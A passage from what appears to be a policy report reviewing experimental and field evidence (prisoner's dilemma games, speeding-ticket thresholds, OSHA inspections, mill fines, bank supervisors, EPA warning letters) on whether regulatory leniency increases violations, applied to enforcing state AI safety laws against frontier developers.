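| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Accidents did almost no damage once players could recognise them. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, players responded to the intention 82% of the time. At the higher gain they were also less lenient, letting 55% of first defections pass instead of 66%. This suggests that much of the leniency in the earlier experiment arose because people couldn't tell which defections were deliberate.

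Making intentions visible also changed which strategies did well at the lower gain. Always defecting earned the most points when intentions were hidden. When they were visible, it earned 4.1 points per partner, compared with 5.5 for a version of tit for tat that responded only to intentions.

Some players still judged their partners by outcomes. At the lower gain, about 15% followed a strategy that counted accidental defections against their partner. At the higher gain, about 19% excused a partner who had tried to defect but was made to cooperate by the computer. A regulator makes the same choice as this second group when it overlooks a deliberately skipped safety test because the model turned out to be harmless.

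The groups who saw intentions were small, with 44 people at the lower gain and 40 at the higher, and most of the comparison sessions came from the earlier experiment. The computer also displayed intentions accurately. An AI developer that misses a test gives its own explanation, so a regulator would need internal messages, logs or witnesses to get comparable evidence.

### Harrington's scheme with real people

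Cason and Gangadharan tested the two-group inspection model on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each made 61 choices to "comply" or "violate". In the good group, inspectors came 20% of the time and the fine was 50 experimental dollars. In the strict group, they came 50% of the time and the fine was 300. Anyone caught violating in the good group moved to the strict one, and a clean inspection there brought either a 10% or a 90% chance of release. The researchers also varied the cost of complying. The final column below combines their counts for the two groups:

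| Cost of complying | Chance of release | Violations in good group | Violations in strict group | Model's prediction for strict group | Violations overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 73% | 22% | 0% | 47% |
| 100 | 90% | 83% | 18% | 0% | 59% |
| 200 | 10% | 86% | 49% | 100% | 58% |
| 200 | 90% | 89% | 37% | 0% | 70% |
| 375 | 10% | 90% | 81% | 100% | 83% |
| 375 | 90% | 93% | 64% | 100% | 81% |

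The model predicted that everyone in the good group would violate at these costs, and most did. The prospect of release also improved behaviour in the strict group, as Harrington expected, but by far less than the model predicted. At a cost of 200, raising the chance of release from 10% to 90% should have cut violations there from 100% to zero, but they fell only from 49% to 37%.

Overall, easier release made compliance worse at the two lower costs. At a cost of 200, it should have reduced long-run violations from 100% to 69% under the model, but violations rose from 58% to 70%. When release was unlikely, students in the strict group already complied about half the time, so releasing them quickly mostly moved them to the group where they nearly always violated.

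Cason and Gangadharan explain the muted responses by supposing that people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options pay nearly the same. In their version, a person picks a strategy with expected payoff U with probability proportional to exp(U/μ), where a larger μ means more random choices. Take a student in the strict group with a compliance cost of 100 and a 10% chance of release. Always complying is worth 3,000, always violating 2,500, and violating only in the good group about 3,125. With μ at 976, the value that best fits all the main treatments together, the chance of choosing to violate always is

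exp(2500/976) ÷ [exp(3000/976) + exp(2500/976) + exp(3125/976)] ≈ 22%,

which matches the observed rate. The same μ comes within 14 percentage points of the observed rate in every treatment. The researchers also tested whether aversion to risk could explain the pattern and found no sign of it.

In the previous section's example, a fine of 0.87 times the compliance cost was in theory just enough to make a firm in the strict group comply. But at that level the firm is almost indifferent between complying and violating, and people who choose like these students would comply only about half the time. An agency would therefore need a fine well above the theoretical minimum.

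### Punishment of unpredictable strength

An agency can identify a violation correctly and still be inconsistent about the penalty. *The cost of noise* (Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak, 2022) studied a version of this problem online with 320 people from 41 countries. In each of 20 rounds, each member of a group of four received 10 coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The researchers doubled the fund and divided it equally, so the group gained from every contribution but the contributor got back only half of it. Players then saw what the others had given and could pay to punish them.

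In the control condition, each coin spent on punishment took exactly 3 coins from its target. In the other conditions the amount varied at random between 2 and 4, 1 and 5, or 0 and 6, always averaging 3. Average earnings fell from 10.1 coins a round in the control to 5.6 under the widest variation. The share of players who contributed at least 8 coins on average fell from 62% to 31%, and many settled on contributing about half of what they had.

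Players also punished more. The chance that a player punished someone in a given round rose from 35% to 53%, and average spending on punishment rose from 1.95 to 2.8 coins. Since each coin spent destroyed about four in total, the extra punishment accounts for roughly 3.4 of the 4.5 coins lost. Players roughly doubled their spending on punishing people who had contributed more than they had, from 0.42 to 0.93 coins, and they punished more after others had punished them, which suggests revenge.

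Salahshour and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found no effect of uncertain punishment on cooperation, and that another experiment was interpreted as evidence that uncertainty makes people more law-abiding. In the 2021 preprint of *The cost of noise*, they report that 96 groups finished and that they removed 16 because members repeatedly failed to respond.

Contributions were always visible in this experiment, so nobody was punished because of a mistake about what they had done. Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017), in *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game*, studied noise that sometimes makes cooperators look like defectors. They tested whether requiring several group members to agree on a punishment would increase cooperation, since agreement makes mistaken punishments rarer, and found that it did not.

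### From the laboratory to AI developers

The players in these experiments had little at stake. The Purdue students earned a median of $12.75, and the players in the first Harvard experiment averaged $22. A frontier developer has lawyers and far more money at risk, so it would probably calculate more carefully, which may lead to more violations. The Purdue students' choices became less random with practice, and in the later sequences those in the good group with a compliance cost of 200 and a 90% chance of release violated 96% of the time. A company is also more likely than a student to notice that a lenient partner will excuse an opening defection. Both points suggest that the experiments understate how far developers would exploit leniency, although Cason and Gangadharan leave open whether groups make fewer random errors than individuals.

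The prisoner's dilemma also puts equals against each other. Each player can reward or hurt the other, and a player who excuses a defection bears the loss, whereas a regulator who excuses a skipped safety test passes the risk to the public. The regulator may also have little to offer in return for good behaviour under a law like SB 53, which creates no licence to grant or renew. If the developer gains little from the relationship, the game looks more like the 3-point sessions, where leniency lost money, than the 8-point ones. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, also found that circumstances mattered in a different game, where severe punishment had a clear advantage over mild punishment only when people were very unlikely to cooperate without it.

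The public goods result applies least directly to AI rules, because most of the lost earnings came from players punishing one another, and a developer can't fine its regulator in retaliation. The fall in contributions was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how much each group punished. The result is still a reason for caution about the state AI laws, which set maximum penalties, so a developer has to guess how large the fine for a late notice will be.

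Perhaps the largest difference is that the Harvard players knew the error rate. When one move in eight goes wrong, a partner who always means to cooperate will defect twice in a row only one time in 64, so two defections in a row are good evidence of bad intent. If one move in three went wrong, this would happen one time in nine. Nobody has established how often a careful AI developer misses a deadline or tests the wrong version of a model. The developer also influences the rate by deciding how much to spend on avoiding mistakes, and it benefits if the regulator believes mistakes are common.

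## Do people and firms settle just under the enforced limit?

Authorities create something close to an experiment when they punish everyone on one side of a line and nobody on the other. Suppose police ticket every car going 64 km/h or faster on a road with a 50 km/h limit. A driver at 63.9 km/h and a driver at 64.1 km/h are probably much alike, but only the faster one gets a ticket. If researchers follow thousands of these drivers and find that those just above the line later speed less than those just below it, the ticket is the likely reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, works only if drivers don't choose which side of the line they land on.

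If drivers know where the line is and can control their speed closely, too many of them should turn up just below it. Economists call such a heap bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of drivers at each speed, use the curve to predict how many there would be just below the line if the line didn't exist, and calculate

excess = (observed − predicted) ÷ predicted.

If the curve predicts 100 drivers and 136 appear, the excess is 36%. A heap suggests shading but doesn't prove it, because rounding or inaccurate records can also produce one. It also doesn't show how many drivers slowed down to avoid a larger fine and how many sped up because they expected no penalty below the line.

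### A line that drivers couldn't see

The town of Ricany, near Prague, installed speed cameras on five commuter roads in 2014. The cameras recorded every passing car, speeding or not. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) uses these records, which cover 26 million trips by more than 1.3 million cars. Local police sent tickets only to cars measured at least 14 km/h over the limit, and they never announced this threshold. The basic fine was about $39 and did not rise for repeat offences.

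Dušek and Traxler recorded each car's highest speed over four months, then compared how cars just above and just below the ticketing threshold were driven over the next four. A ticket cut the share of trips above the speed limit by about a third, from 30% to 20%. The share of trips fast enough to get another ticket fell by 70%, and drivers showed no sign of returning to their old habits two years later. Letting drivers off without telling them therefore led to more speeding than giving them a small fine.

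But the researchers found no cluster of speeds just below the ticketing threshold, even among local cars that passed the cameras often, and none developed over time. Drivers who got a ticket mostly slowed to just under the legal limit. Their trips at 7 to 14 km/h over the limit, which the police never ticketed, fell by about half, much like their faster trips. They seem to have learned that the cameras were working, but not where the threshold was. However, drivers who went on to get a second ticket had slowed down only modestly after their first.

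Dušek and Traxler argue that authorities may do better to keep enforcement thresholds secret, since drivers who don't know the threshold leave themselves a wider margin. Secrecy would be harder to maintain with AI companies, because a developer can keep a record of which late filings drew a response. A developer also chooses the exact day on which it files a risk summary, so it could file just within a known threshold. Drivers in Ricany would have struggled to stay just below the speed threshold even if they had known it, because the cameras measured average speed over several hundred metres.

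### Steps that drivers knew about

German speeding penalties rise in steps that the law sets out publicly. Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017), in *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, surveyed about 1,000 licence holders and found that they knew fairly well where the steps were. They also examined 154,970 tickets from stretches of motorway with a 100 km/h limit, issued in 2005–2006 and from January 2009 to March 2010. Fines above the 20 km/h step rose in February 2009.

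| Step (km/h over the limit) | Fine below and above the step, before the rise | Fine below and above the step, after the rise | Other penalties that begin above the step | Excess of drivers just below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | €30 and €63.50 | €30 and €93.50 | Penalty points | Positive, but too imprecise to rely on |
| 25 | €63.50 and €73.50 | €93.50 and €103.50 | More points; a driving ban for a second such offence within a year | 36% |
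| 30 | €73.50 and €98.50 | €103.50 and €143.50 | None | 42% |
| 40 | €98.50 and €123.50 | €143.50 and €183.50 | A one-month driving ban | None |

Before setting a penalty, German police subtract 3% from the measured speed and round down, so they record both 133 and 134 km/h as 129. This produced an artificial spike just below the 30 km/h step. The 42% in the table is the figure after the researchers corrected for this.

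Surprisingly, drivers don't cluster at 40 km/h, even though crossing that step means losing their licence for a month. Traxler and colleagues suggest that people who drive this fast either value speed very highly or don't expect to pass a speed camera. If so, clear and severe penalties for serious violations may have little effect on the people most inclined to commit them.

After the 2009 increase, the share of all measured cars going more than 20 km/h over the limit fell from 3.0% to 2.3%. Among tickets for speeds close to the 20 km/h step, the share at or just below it rose by about five percentage points. This suggests that some of the drivers ticketed at or just below the step had slowed down, so the clustering there partly reflected better behaviour. This estimate is less reliable than the one from Ricany because other things may also have changed between the two periods.

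By contrast, *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* (Kaila, 2026) found no clustering of drivers just below the speed at which Finnish fines jump, even among high earners. Drivers in Finland pay a fixed fine of up to €200 until they exceed the limit by more than 20 km/h, after which the fine depends on their income and has no upper limit. For the top quarter of earners, crossing that threshold raised the fine by about €500 on average. In 2019 the police fined one professional ice hockey player about €120,000.

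Becker's model predicts that well-informed drivers would avoid such a jump in the fine. Kaila suggests that Finnish drivers fail to do so because they don't understand the schedule and assume that fines rise steadily with speed. They did respond to larger fines after paying them. Drivers just above the line, whose fines averaged about €200 more, were 15% less likely to reoffend over the next six months than those just below it, although the effect had faded by the end of a year. German drivers face a simpler schedule that is the same for everyone, which may be why some of them drive just below the steps. A frontier developer has lawyers to read the rules, so it is likely to act more like the informed German drivers than the Finnish ones.

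### What happened when police cut the tolerance

Clustering just under the enforced limit shows how people respond to that limit, but reducing the tolerance is a better test of whether tolerance encourages violations. In September 2007, Finnish police lowered the speed at which fixed cameras on a two-lane rural road triggered a response, from about 20 km/h over the limit to 4 km/h over, and announced the change. *Effects of reduced threshold of automated speed enforcement on speed and safety* (Luoma, Rajamäki and Malmivuo, 2012) compared the road with a similar one where nothing had changed. Average speed fell by 2.5 km/h, and the share of drivers breaking the limit fell by 11.8 percentage points.

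According to *What can Estonia learn from the Finnish Experience* (Kallberg, 2010), that was a drop of about half, which implies that about a quarter of drivers had been speeding before. Kallberg also reports that the police processed no more offences under the stricter threshold than under the old one. Enough drivers had slowed down to offset the change.

This is good evidence that a generous tolerance had been encouraging small violations. But the trial covered only 43 km of road, and it can't separate the effect of the new threshold from that of the publicity. The publicity may have been essential, since drivers who haven't heard about a change can't respond to it until they get tickets.

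Finnish police had typically tolerated speeds 15 to 20 km/h over the limit, but in 2009 they introduced uniform national thresholds. Drivers 6 to 10 km/h over the limit now got a written notice instead of being ignored, and those 11 km/h or more over had to pay a penalty. Kallberg had only early results, but drivers seemed to know about the change and some had adjusted their speed.

The Australian state of Victoria also lowered its camera threshold in the early 2000s. *Overall impact during 2001-2004 of Victorian speed-related package* (D'Elia, Newstead and Cameron, 2007) estimates that crashes causing injury or death fell by 3.8% overall, and by 10% in the second half of 2004. But Victoria also increased camera hours by half, hid more of its cameras, lowered the general urban speed limit, changed its penalties and ran an advertising campaign. These figures don't show how much of the improvement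 came from the lower threshold.

### Officers who write down a lower speed

In Florida, about a third of the highway patrol's speeding tickets are for exactly 9 mph over the limit, just below the speed at which the fine rises by $75. Fewer than 1% are for 8 or 10 mph over. The cluster at 9 mph comes from lenient officers, who stop faster drivers and write down a lower speed to reduce the fine. *Police Discretion and Public Safety* (Goncalves and Mello, 2025) shows that about a quarter of officers almost never write 9 mph on a ticket, while others on the same patrols do it often, so drivers' choice of speed can't explain the cluster.

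Drivers don't choose which officer stops them, so Goncalves and Mello estimated the effect of this leniency by comparing drivers stopped by strict and lenient officers in the same area at similar times. They used almost 1.7 million tickets written by 1,960 officers between 2007 and 2016. A full fine, about $125 more than a lenient one, reduced a driver's chance of committing any new traffic offence in the next year by 1.6 percentage points and of committing a speeding offence by 1.4 points, or 8.5%. It also appeared to reduce crashes, but that estimate is less certain.

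From the standpoint of safety, the officers also tended to be lenient with the wrong drivers. They gave full fines more often to drivers who were likely to reoffend regardless of the fine, and discounts to drivers who would have responded more strongly to a full fine. In Florida, a full fine had a larger effect on drivers with a lower risk of reoffending, contrary to Stigler's argument for going easy on first offenders, which was that a heavy penalty achieves little against someone who is unlikely to offend again. Goncalves and Mello estimate that ending the discounts would reduce the overall reoffending rate by 2.2%. They don't claim that this modest gain outweighs every reason for leniency, since officers may think it fair to save the harshest fines for the worst drivers.

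The size of the fine mattered more in Florida than in Ricany, where Dušek and Traxler found little extra effect on average when the fine rose from about $39 to $82. That increase was much smaller in dollars than the one in Florida, which may explain part of the difference. Every driver in these comparisons got a ticket, so the results concern reduced penalties rather than full forgiveness.

Goncalves and Mello think that officers write down lower speeds mainly to avoid traffic court. A full fine raised a driver's chance of contesting the ticket by about 42%, and the officer is expected to attend the hearing. AI auditors may face a similar temptation. An Illinois auditor who calls a departure from a safety framework "material" can expect an argument with the developer, which the auditor could avoid by calling it immaterial. If auditors responded as the Florida officers did, violations would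 gather just below the level reported to the state, even if developers weren't aiming for it.

### Why dropping a prosecution reduced reoffending

The driving studies mostly suggest that leniency leads to more violations, but a study of prosecutors in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston, found the opposite. *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) examined cases from 2004 to 2018 involving nonviolent minor offences, such as petty theft, trespassing and driving without a valid licence. Each case went to whichever prosecutor was working in the courtroom that day, and some prosecutors dropped many more cases than others. This made it possible to compare similar people whose cases had gone to strict and lenient prosecutors.

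For the people whose treatment depended on which prosecutor they got, about a tenth of the sample, dropping the case reduced the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 53% and the number of new complaints by 60%. The effect was largest for those without a criminal record, whose chance of a new complaint fell by 81%. For people with a record, the results were too uncertain to show a benefit, and reoffending may have increased.

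This pattern points to the record as the cause. In Massachusetts, a prosecution puts the charge on a statewide record that some employers can see, even without a conviction. Someone with a new record may find it harder to get work and has less to lose from offending again. A speeding ticket costs money but doesn't usually create a criminal record. Agan and colleagues give this as a reason not to apply the results of driving studies to misdemeanours, and it is also a reason not to apply their results to speeding. Their study shows that a penalty can do lasting damage, but not that people behave better whenever an authority overlooks a violation.

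The leniency also differed in kind, because a driver just below the Ricany threshold heard nothing, while the Suffolk defendants knew that the police had caught them and that a prosecutor had their case. Being let off then may have worked partly as a warning, although the Suffolk study didn't test this.

Leniency can also encourage offenses by people who have never been caught, which a comparison of defendants would miss. The county provided some evidence on this when a newly elected district attorney told prosecutors to drop most cases of this kind. New complaints against the defendants fell again, and Agan and colleagues found no apparent increase in reported crime. However, the main analysis left out two thirds of the otherwise eligible cases because the prosecutor's name was missing. The results were similar when the researchers inferred missing names from the prosecutors recorded in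 the same court on the same day or in the same week.

The fines in the state AI laws resemble speeding tickets more than prosecutions, since a developer can pay $1 million and keep operating. The Suffolk result would become more relevant if a minor violation shut a company out of government contracts or permanently marked it as unsafe, because the company would then have less of a reputation left to protect.

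### Chips designed to fit under the limit

Firms can settle just below a limit without breaking any rule. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, defining the restricted chips by technical measurements. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, responded with two products for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. Export Compliance Daily describes both as chips the company developed to comply with the controls.

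Nvidia stayed under the legal limit itself, unlike a driver who exceeds the speed limit but stays below the speed at which police issue tickets. This is lawful avoidance, so the government could not punish it and could only change the rule. That took a year, during which Nvidia was free to sell the chips.

The earlier rule had identified restricted chips partly by interconnect bandwidth, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped that measurement and added a limit on performance density to "preempt future workarounds". The new rule covered the A800 and the H800. It also required exporters to notify the government before shipping certain chips that fell just below the new limit, which lets officials see what companies are selling in the range where avoidance is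 most likely.

Nvidia then designed new chips for China again, according to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). But she conceded that designing products just below the line was how export controls had traditionally worked. Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* reports that she proposed a continuing dialogue in which government engineers would explain to companies what the controls are meant to prevent.

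This case shows how precisely a firm can design a product around a limit when the limit is public, the market is valuable and the firm's engineers control the measurement. The Autobahn drivers, by comparison, had to rely on speedometers that can show a speed well above the true one. Because this is a single, conspicuous case, it doesn't show how often firms design products this way.

### Training-compute thresholds

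AI laws set similar thresholds. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25. A developer that keeps a model below these thresholds to avoid the extra duties is acting as lawfully as Nvidia did.

We don't know whether any developer has deliberately kept a model just under a compute threshold, and the methods that worked for speeding would be hard to apply here. There are millions of drivers but only a few models near either threshold. Developers also often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model estimated at 0.9 × 10^26 operations might have used anywhere from 0.45 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^26. Errors that large would hide a cluster of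 models just below the threshold. Even a reliable figure just under the threshold could have an innocent explanation, such as a more efficient training method.

The incentive to stay below the threshold probably varies between companies. Those at the frontier would lose far more by training a weaker model than by writing a safety framework and filing reports. A company slightly behind them might give up little by stopping at 0.9 × 10^26 operations, and it would avoid California's framework and reporting duties for large developers. The EU has weakened this incentive by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's threshold.

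A developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and reported 0.9 × 10^26 would be breaking the law. The regulator couldn't tell it apart from one that had really stopped at 0.9 × 10^26 unless it could inspect the training logs or the bills for computing time.

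## What enforcement records in other industries show

Regulators' records are more relevant to AI companies than speeding tickets are, because they follow factories, mills and banks for years. But inspectors tend to fine the workplaces in the worst condition, and a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will often improve the next year even without a fine. A simple before-and-after comparison would make the fine look like the cause of that improvement. Better studies compare each firm with similar ones, or use cases where a firm was treated strictly for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

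### Inspections with and without penalties

The longest record comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and can fine employers. In *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, Gray and Scholz (1991) followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Plants that OSHA inspected and penalised had 22% fewer injuries over the next few years, while inspections without penalties appeared to have no effect.

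*A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) linked injury claims to inspection results for single-site Pennsylvania manufacturers with more than ten employees between 1998 and 2005. Injuries fell by an average of 19–24% a year in the two years after an inspection with a penalty. The researchers found no such effect after inspections without penalties, or at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

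These results are weaker evidence against leniency than they seem. An inspection can end without a penalty because the inspector let a violation pass or because there was nothing to penalise. A workplace that was already following the rules has little to fix, so its injury rate is less likely to fall. A better test would be to fine only some of the workplaces with the same violations and compare the results.

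Washington State offers a comparison with a softer kind of visit. Its safety agency inspects workplaces, but employers can also ask for a consultation, in which an adviser helps them find hazards without imposing penalties. Foley, in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023*, reports how injury claims changed in the year after each kind of visit, allowing for a firm's size and earlier claims. The figures are averages over five years:

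| Type of visit | Fixed sites, such as factories | Other sites, such as construction and transport |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2% | −3.1% |
| Inspection without a citation | −15.5% | −4.6% |
| Inspection with a citation | −24.7% | −8.3% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | +13.8% |

At fixed sites, claims fell almost as much after a penalty-free advisory consultation as after a citation, which is a formal finding that the employer broke a rule. They also fell after inspections without citations, which would not be expected from the OSHA studies. But employers who ask for advice probably already want to improve. The samples are also small. In the latest year, only 101 of the 17,999 businesses in the analysis had a consultation, and 42 of those visits were in construction, transport and similar industries, where the results vary widely from year to year. *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation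 visits on workers' compensation claims* (2012), an earlier analysis of ten years of Washington data by Foley, Fan and colleagues, also found that inspections with citations reduced claims more than those without, and that consultations might help too.

Reviewers of such studies disagree about how much they prove. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) kept 43 studies out of nearly 12,000 search results, sorted them into nine groups, and found strong evidence for three. According to a summary by AWCBC, the association of Canadian workers' compensation boards, there was strong evidence both that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties don't. The Washington figures don't support so firm a conclusion about inspections without penalties.

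Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, were more sceptical. They rated the evidence as low or very low in quality, called the effect of fines uncertain and found no usable studies of warnings. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, combined 12 studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than uninspected ones. But the studies' results differed far more than chance could explain, and only one of the 31 recent primary studies they reviewed was a randomised trial.

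The case for inspecting is therefore stronger than the case for any particular response afterwards. Bondebjerg and colleagues mapped this research in *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment* and found 21 studies of inspections and only five of sanctions.

The results for large employers are the most relevant to AI companies and the least settled. Gray and Scholz found a clear effect of penalties at large plants, but Haviland and colleagues found none above 250 employees, possibly because the fines were too small for big employers to notice. The same could be true of a $1 million fine on a frontier developer.

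### How one mill's fine affects the others

The workplace studies look mainly at the inspected firm. If other firms hear about a fine and become more careful, this method misses part of the benefit. The method may even hide the benefit, because the comparison firms have improved too.

In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) measured this wider effect among 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges monthly, so the researchers could see violations whether or not an inspector had visited. About 2% of mills broke their discharge limits in an average month, and just under half did so at least once in the nine years.

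One additional fine on a mill reduced violations across the whole state by about two thirds in the following year. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. In a state with 20 mills, a 2% monthly violation rate means about five violations a year, so a single fine would prevent about three. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, although 18 of the 23 authorities issued them for these discharges and only eight imposed fines.

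A regulator deciding whether to forgive a firm therefore has to consider how other firms will respond. Waiving a mill's fine might earn that mill's goodwill, but the other 19 mills in the state would also learn how the regulator treats violations. A study that followed only the forgiven mill could find that leniency worked even if compliance at the other mills got worse.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the mills supplied the data. After a fine, a mill might report fewer violations instead of committing fewer. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported different levels of compliance when an inspector was present, and found no sign that they did. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand, and a mill that usually underreported violations would have passed this test if it cleaned up briefly for the visit. Mill employees who falsified reports also risked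 prison. California's AI law provides only for civil penalties against the company, so a developer that feared a fine would have less reason than a mill to report honestly.

News of a fine should spread faster among AI developers than among mills. Coglianese's *Building Better Compliance* describes a survey in which only about 40% of managers had heard of a particular penalty in their own state and industry. There are five or six frontier developers, so all of them would know about a fine within a day, and they would probably hear just as quickly that the regulator had let a rival off.

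### First offenders and repeat offenders

Most agencies go easy on firms that rarely break the rules and punish frequent violators more harshly. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, questioned whether this is the best use of a limited budget. Their argument turns on the cost of punishing, since each fine takes staff time, negotiation and sometimes a court case. If P is the expected penalty for a violation and V is the number of violations, the agency's cost is roughly proportional to

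P × V.

A threat against a firm that rarely violates is cheap, because the agency seldom has to carry it out.

Suppose one group of firms commits 100 violations a year and another commits 1,000. Both face an expected penalty of $10,000 per violation, and each dollar of penalty costs the agency 10 cents to impose. When the agency raises the expected penalty to $11,000, violations fall from 100 to 95 in the first group and from 1,000 to 980 in the second. The second group's violations fall by more, but the agency must impose $780,000 more in penalties on that group, compared with $45,000 more on the first. Preventing one violation therefore costs the agency $900 in the first group and $3,900 in the second.

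The gap was even wider in the records of large industrial plants under the US Clean Water Act. An additional sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. This was because those plants were cheaper to punish, not because they were more sensitive to punishment, as low-risk drivers were in Florida.

The result is a serious objection to forgiving first offenders automatically. But it comes from counting every violation equally, regardless of harm, and it concerns small changes to a system that already punished frequent violators far more severely. It doesn't imply that regulators should ignore a firm's record.

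The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fines repeat violators of air pollution rules more heavily and designates some plants as high-priority violators. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses plants' behaviour to estimate how costly fines, the designation and investment in cleaner equipment are to them. When the economists simulated a system with the same fine for everyone, pollution damage rose by 164%. Escalation gives a plant a reason to invest before its record gets worse, much as the prospect of good standing does in Harrington's two-group model. The 164% figure depends on the economists' model of how plants plan ahead, since no regulator switched to uniform fines.

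The two results are compatible, because a regulator can gain a great deal by punishing repeat violations more severely and still lose by letting first violations go. The cost argument may be even stronger for an AI regulator, because a developer with a large legal budget can make every fine expensive to impose. The regulator would avoid most of that expense if it had a credible threat that it rarely had to carry out.

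Escalating penalties also have to become large enough to matter to the firm. Coglianese describes work by Lund and Sarin on nearly 275 companies that US authorities prosecuted between 2001 and 2018. Companies prosecuted more than once tended to be larger, and their fines tended to be smaller relative to their assets or revenue. Small fines may not have caused the later offences, since a large company has more employees who might break the law and may attract more attention from prosecutors. Still, the pattern is a reason to worry about New York's penalties, because even the higher maximum for repeat violations is tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue.

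### When the same bank gets a lenient and a strict supervisor

State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a schedule set by law. This comes close to an experiment on leniency, because both supervisors apply the same rules to the same bank, and neither they nor the bank choose when the supervisor changes.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Under federal supervision, banks held more capital relative to their risks and reported lower profits and lower-quality assets.

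The last of these findings, that banks disclosed more bad news to the stricter supervisor, counts against the view that leniency earns candour. Banks may have disclosed more because federal examiners pressed them to reclassify doubtful loans, in which case the information came from scrutiny rather than trust. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures and lower repayment of government aid. This evidence is weaker because those states may differ in other ways. Supervisors also gave different weight to the local economy, so some of the leniency may have been meant to protect borrowers in hard times.

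Bank examiners can open the loan files and judge the assets. A strict AI regulator without similar access to test results and internal logs couldn't expect the same improvement in disclosure. The rotation would be easier to copy. Illinois, for example, could require developers to change auditors every few years, which would show whether one auditor consistently overlooked deviations that another reported.

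### Letters that threaten and letters that persuade

The best evidence on warnings comes from a randomised trial with building contractors. The EPA requires firms that renovate homes built before 1978 to hold a certificate in lead-paint safety. Its inspectors reach less than 0.5% of renovators a year, and in California only about 3% of the contractors likely to need a certificate had one. In *Sending a Message*, Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026) worked with the agency to test whether a letter could lead more contractors to get certified.

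They randomly divided 25,000 uncertified Californian contractors into five equal groups. One group received no letter. Another received a basic letter that explained the rule, said how to comply and mentioned possible penalties. The other three received the same letter with an extra passage. The deterrence version said that the EPA gave priority to inspecting uncertified firms and that many of those inspected ended up paying penalties. The market version said that Home Depot, a large retailer, hired only certified contractors for such work. The moral version described what lead does to children and said that the community's health depended on the contractor. The table shows the share that obtained a certificate within four months:

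| Letter | Never certified before | Certificate had lapsed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Basic | 2.2% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Deterrence | 3.3% | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| Market | 1.5% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Moral | 1.9% | 7.6% | 3.3% |

Contractors who received any letter from the regulator were at least 11 times as likely to comply as those who received none, which was the largest difference in the trial. Nobody was punished, so all five groups were treated leniently by the usual definition. The result supports the distinction between a warning and silence.

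The threatening letter did best among contractors who had never been certified. Among those whose certificates had lapsed, it did no better than the basic letter, but did no detectable harm. The market and moral letters did worse than the basic letter in this lapsed group, although advocates of persuasion worry that threats will alienate people who are willing to comply. Short and colleagues suggest that some recipients may have taken the market letter for a sales pitch, and that contractors who had once followed the rule may have resented the moral letter's implication that they were endangering children over a piece of paperwork.

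However, more than 95% of the contractors who received the deterrence letter still had no certificate four months later, although some may not have done work that required one. The trial measured certificates, not lead dust. The EPA had no money for extra inspections, so the effect could fade once contractors noticed that no inspectors came. Short and colleagues caution that large companies with compliance staff may respond differently from small builders, especially to threats the regulator can't carry out.

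That caution applies fully to AI developers. Some contractors probably learned about the rule from the letter, but a frontier developer's lawyers will have read the statute before it took effect and would know exactly how many lawsuits the Attorney General had filed. In this respect, a developer is more like the mills, which were large and well informed and showed no detectable response to formal notices without fines.

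### Deferring punishment for firms that cooperate

A Florida sales tax program is the clearest success for a forgiving approach, at least on the measure its evaluator used. *Enhanced enforcement outcomes through a responsive regulation approach to sales tax enforcement* (Christian, 2017) examines businesses that had evaded or stolen sales tax. Officials worked closely with the targeted businesses and postponed harsher measures depending on how well each one cooperated and how hard it tried to return to compliance and stay there.

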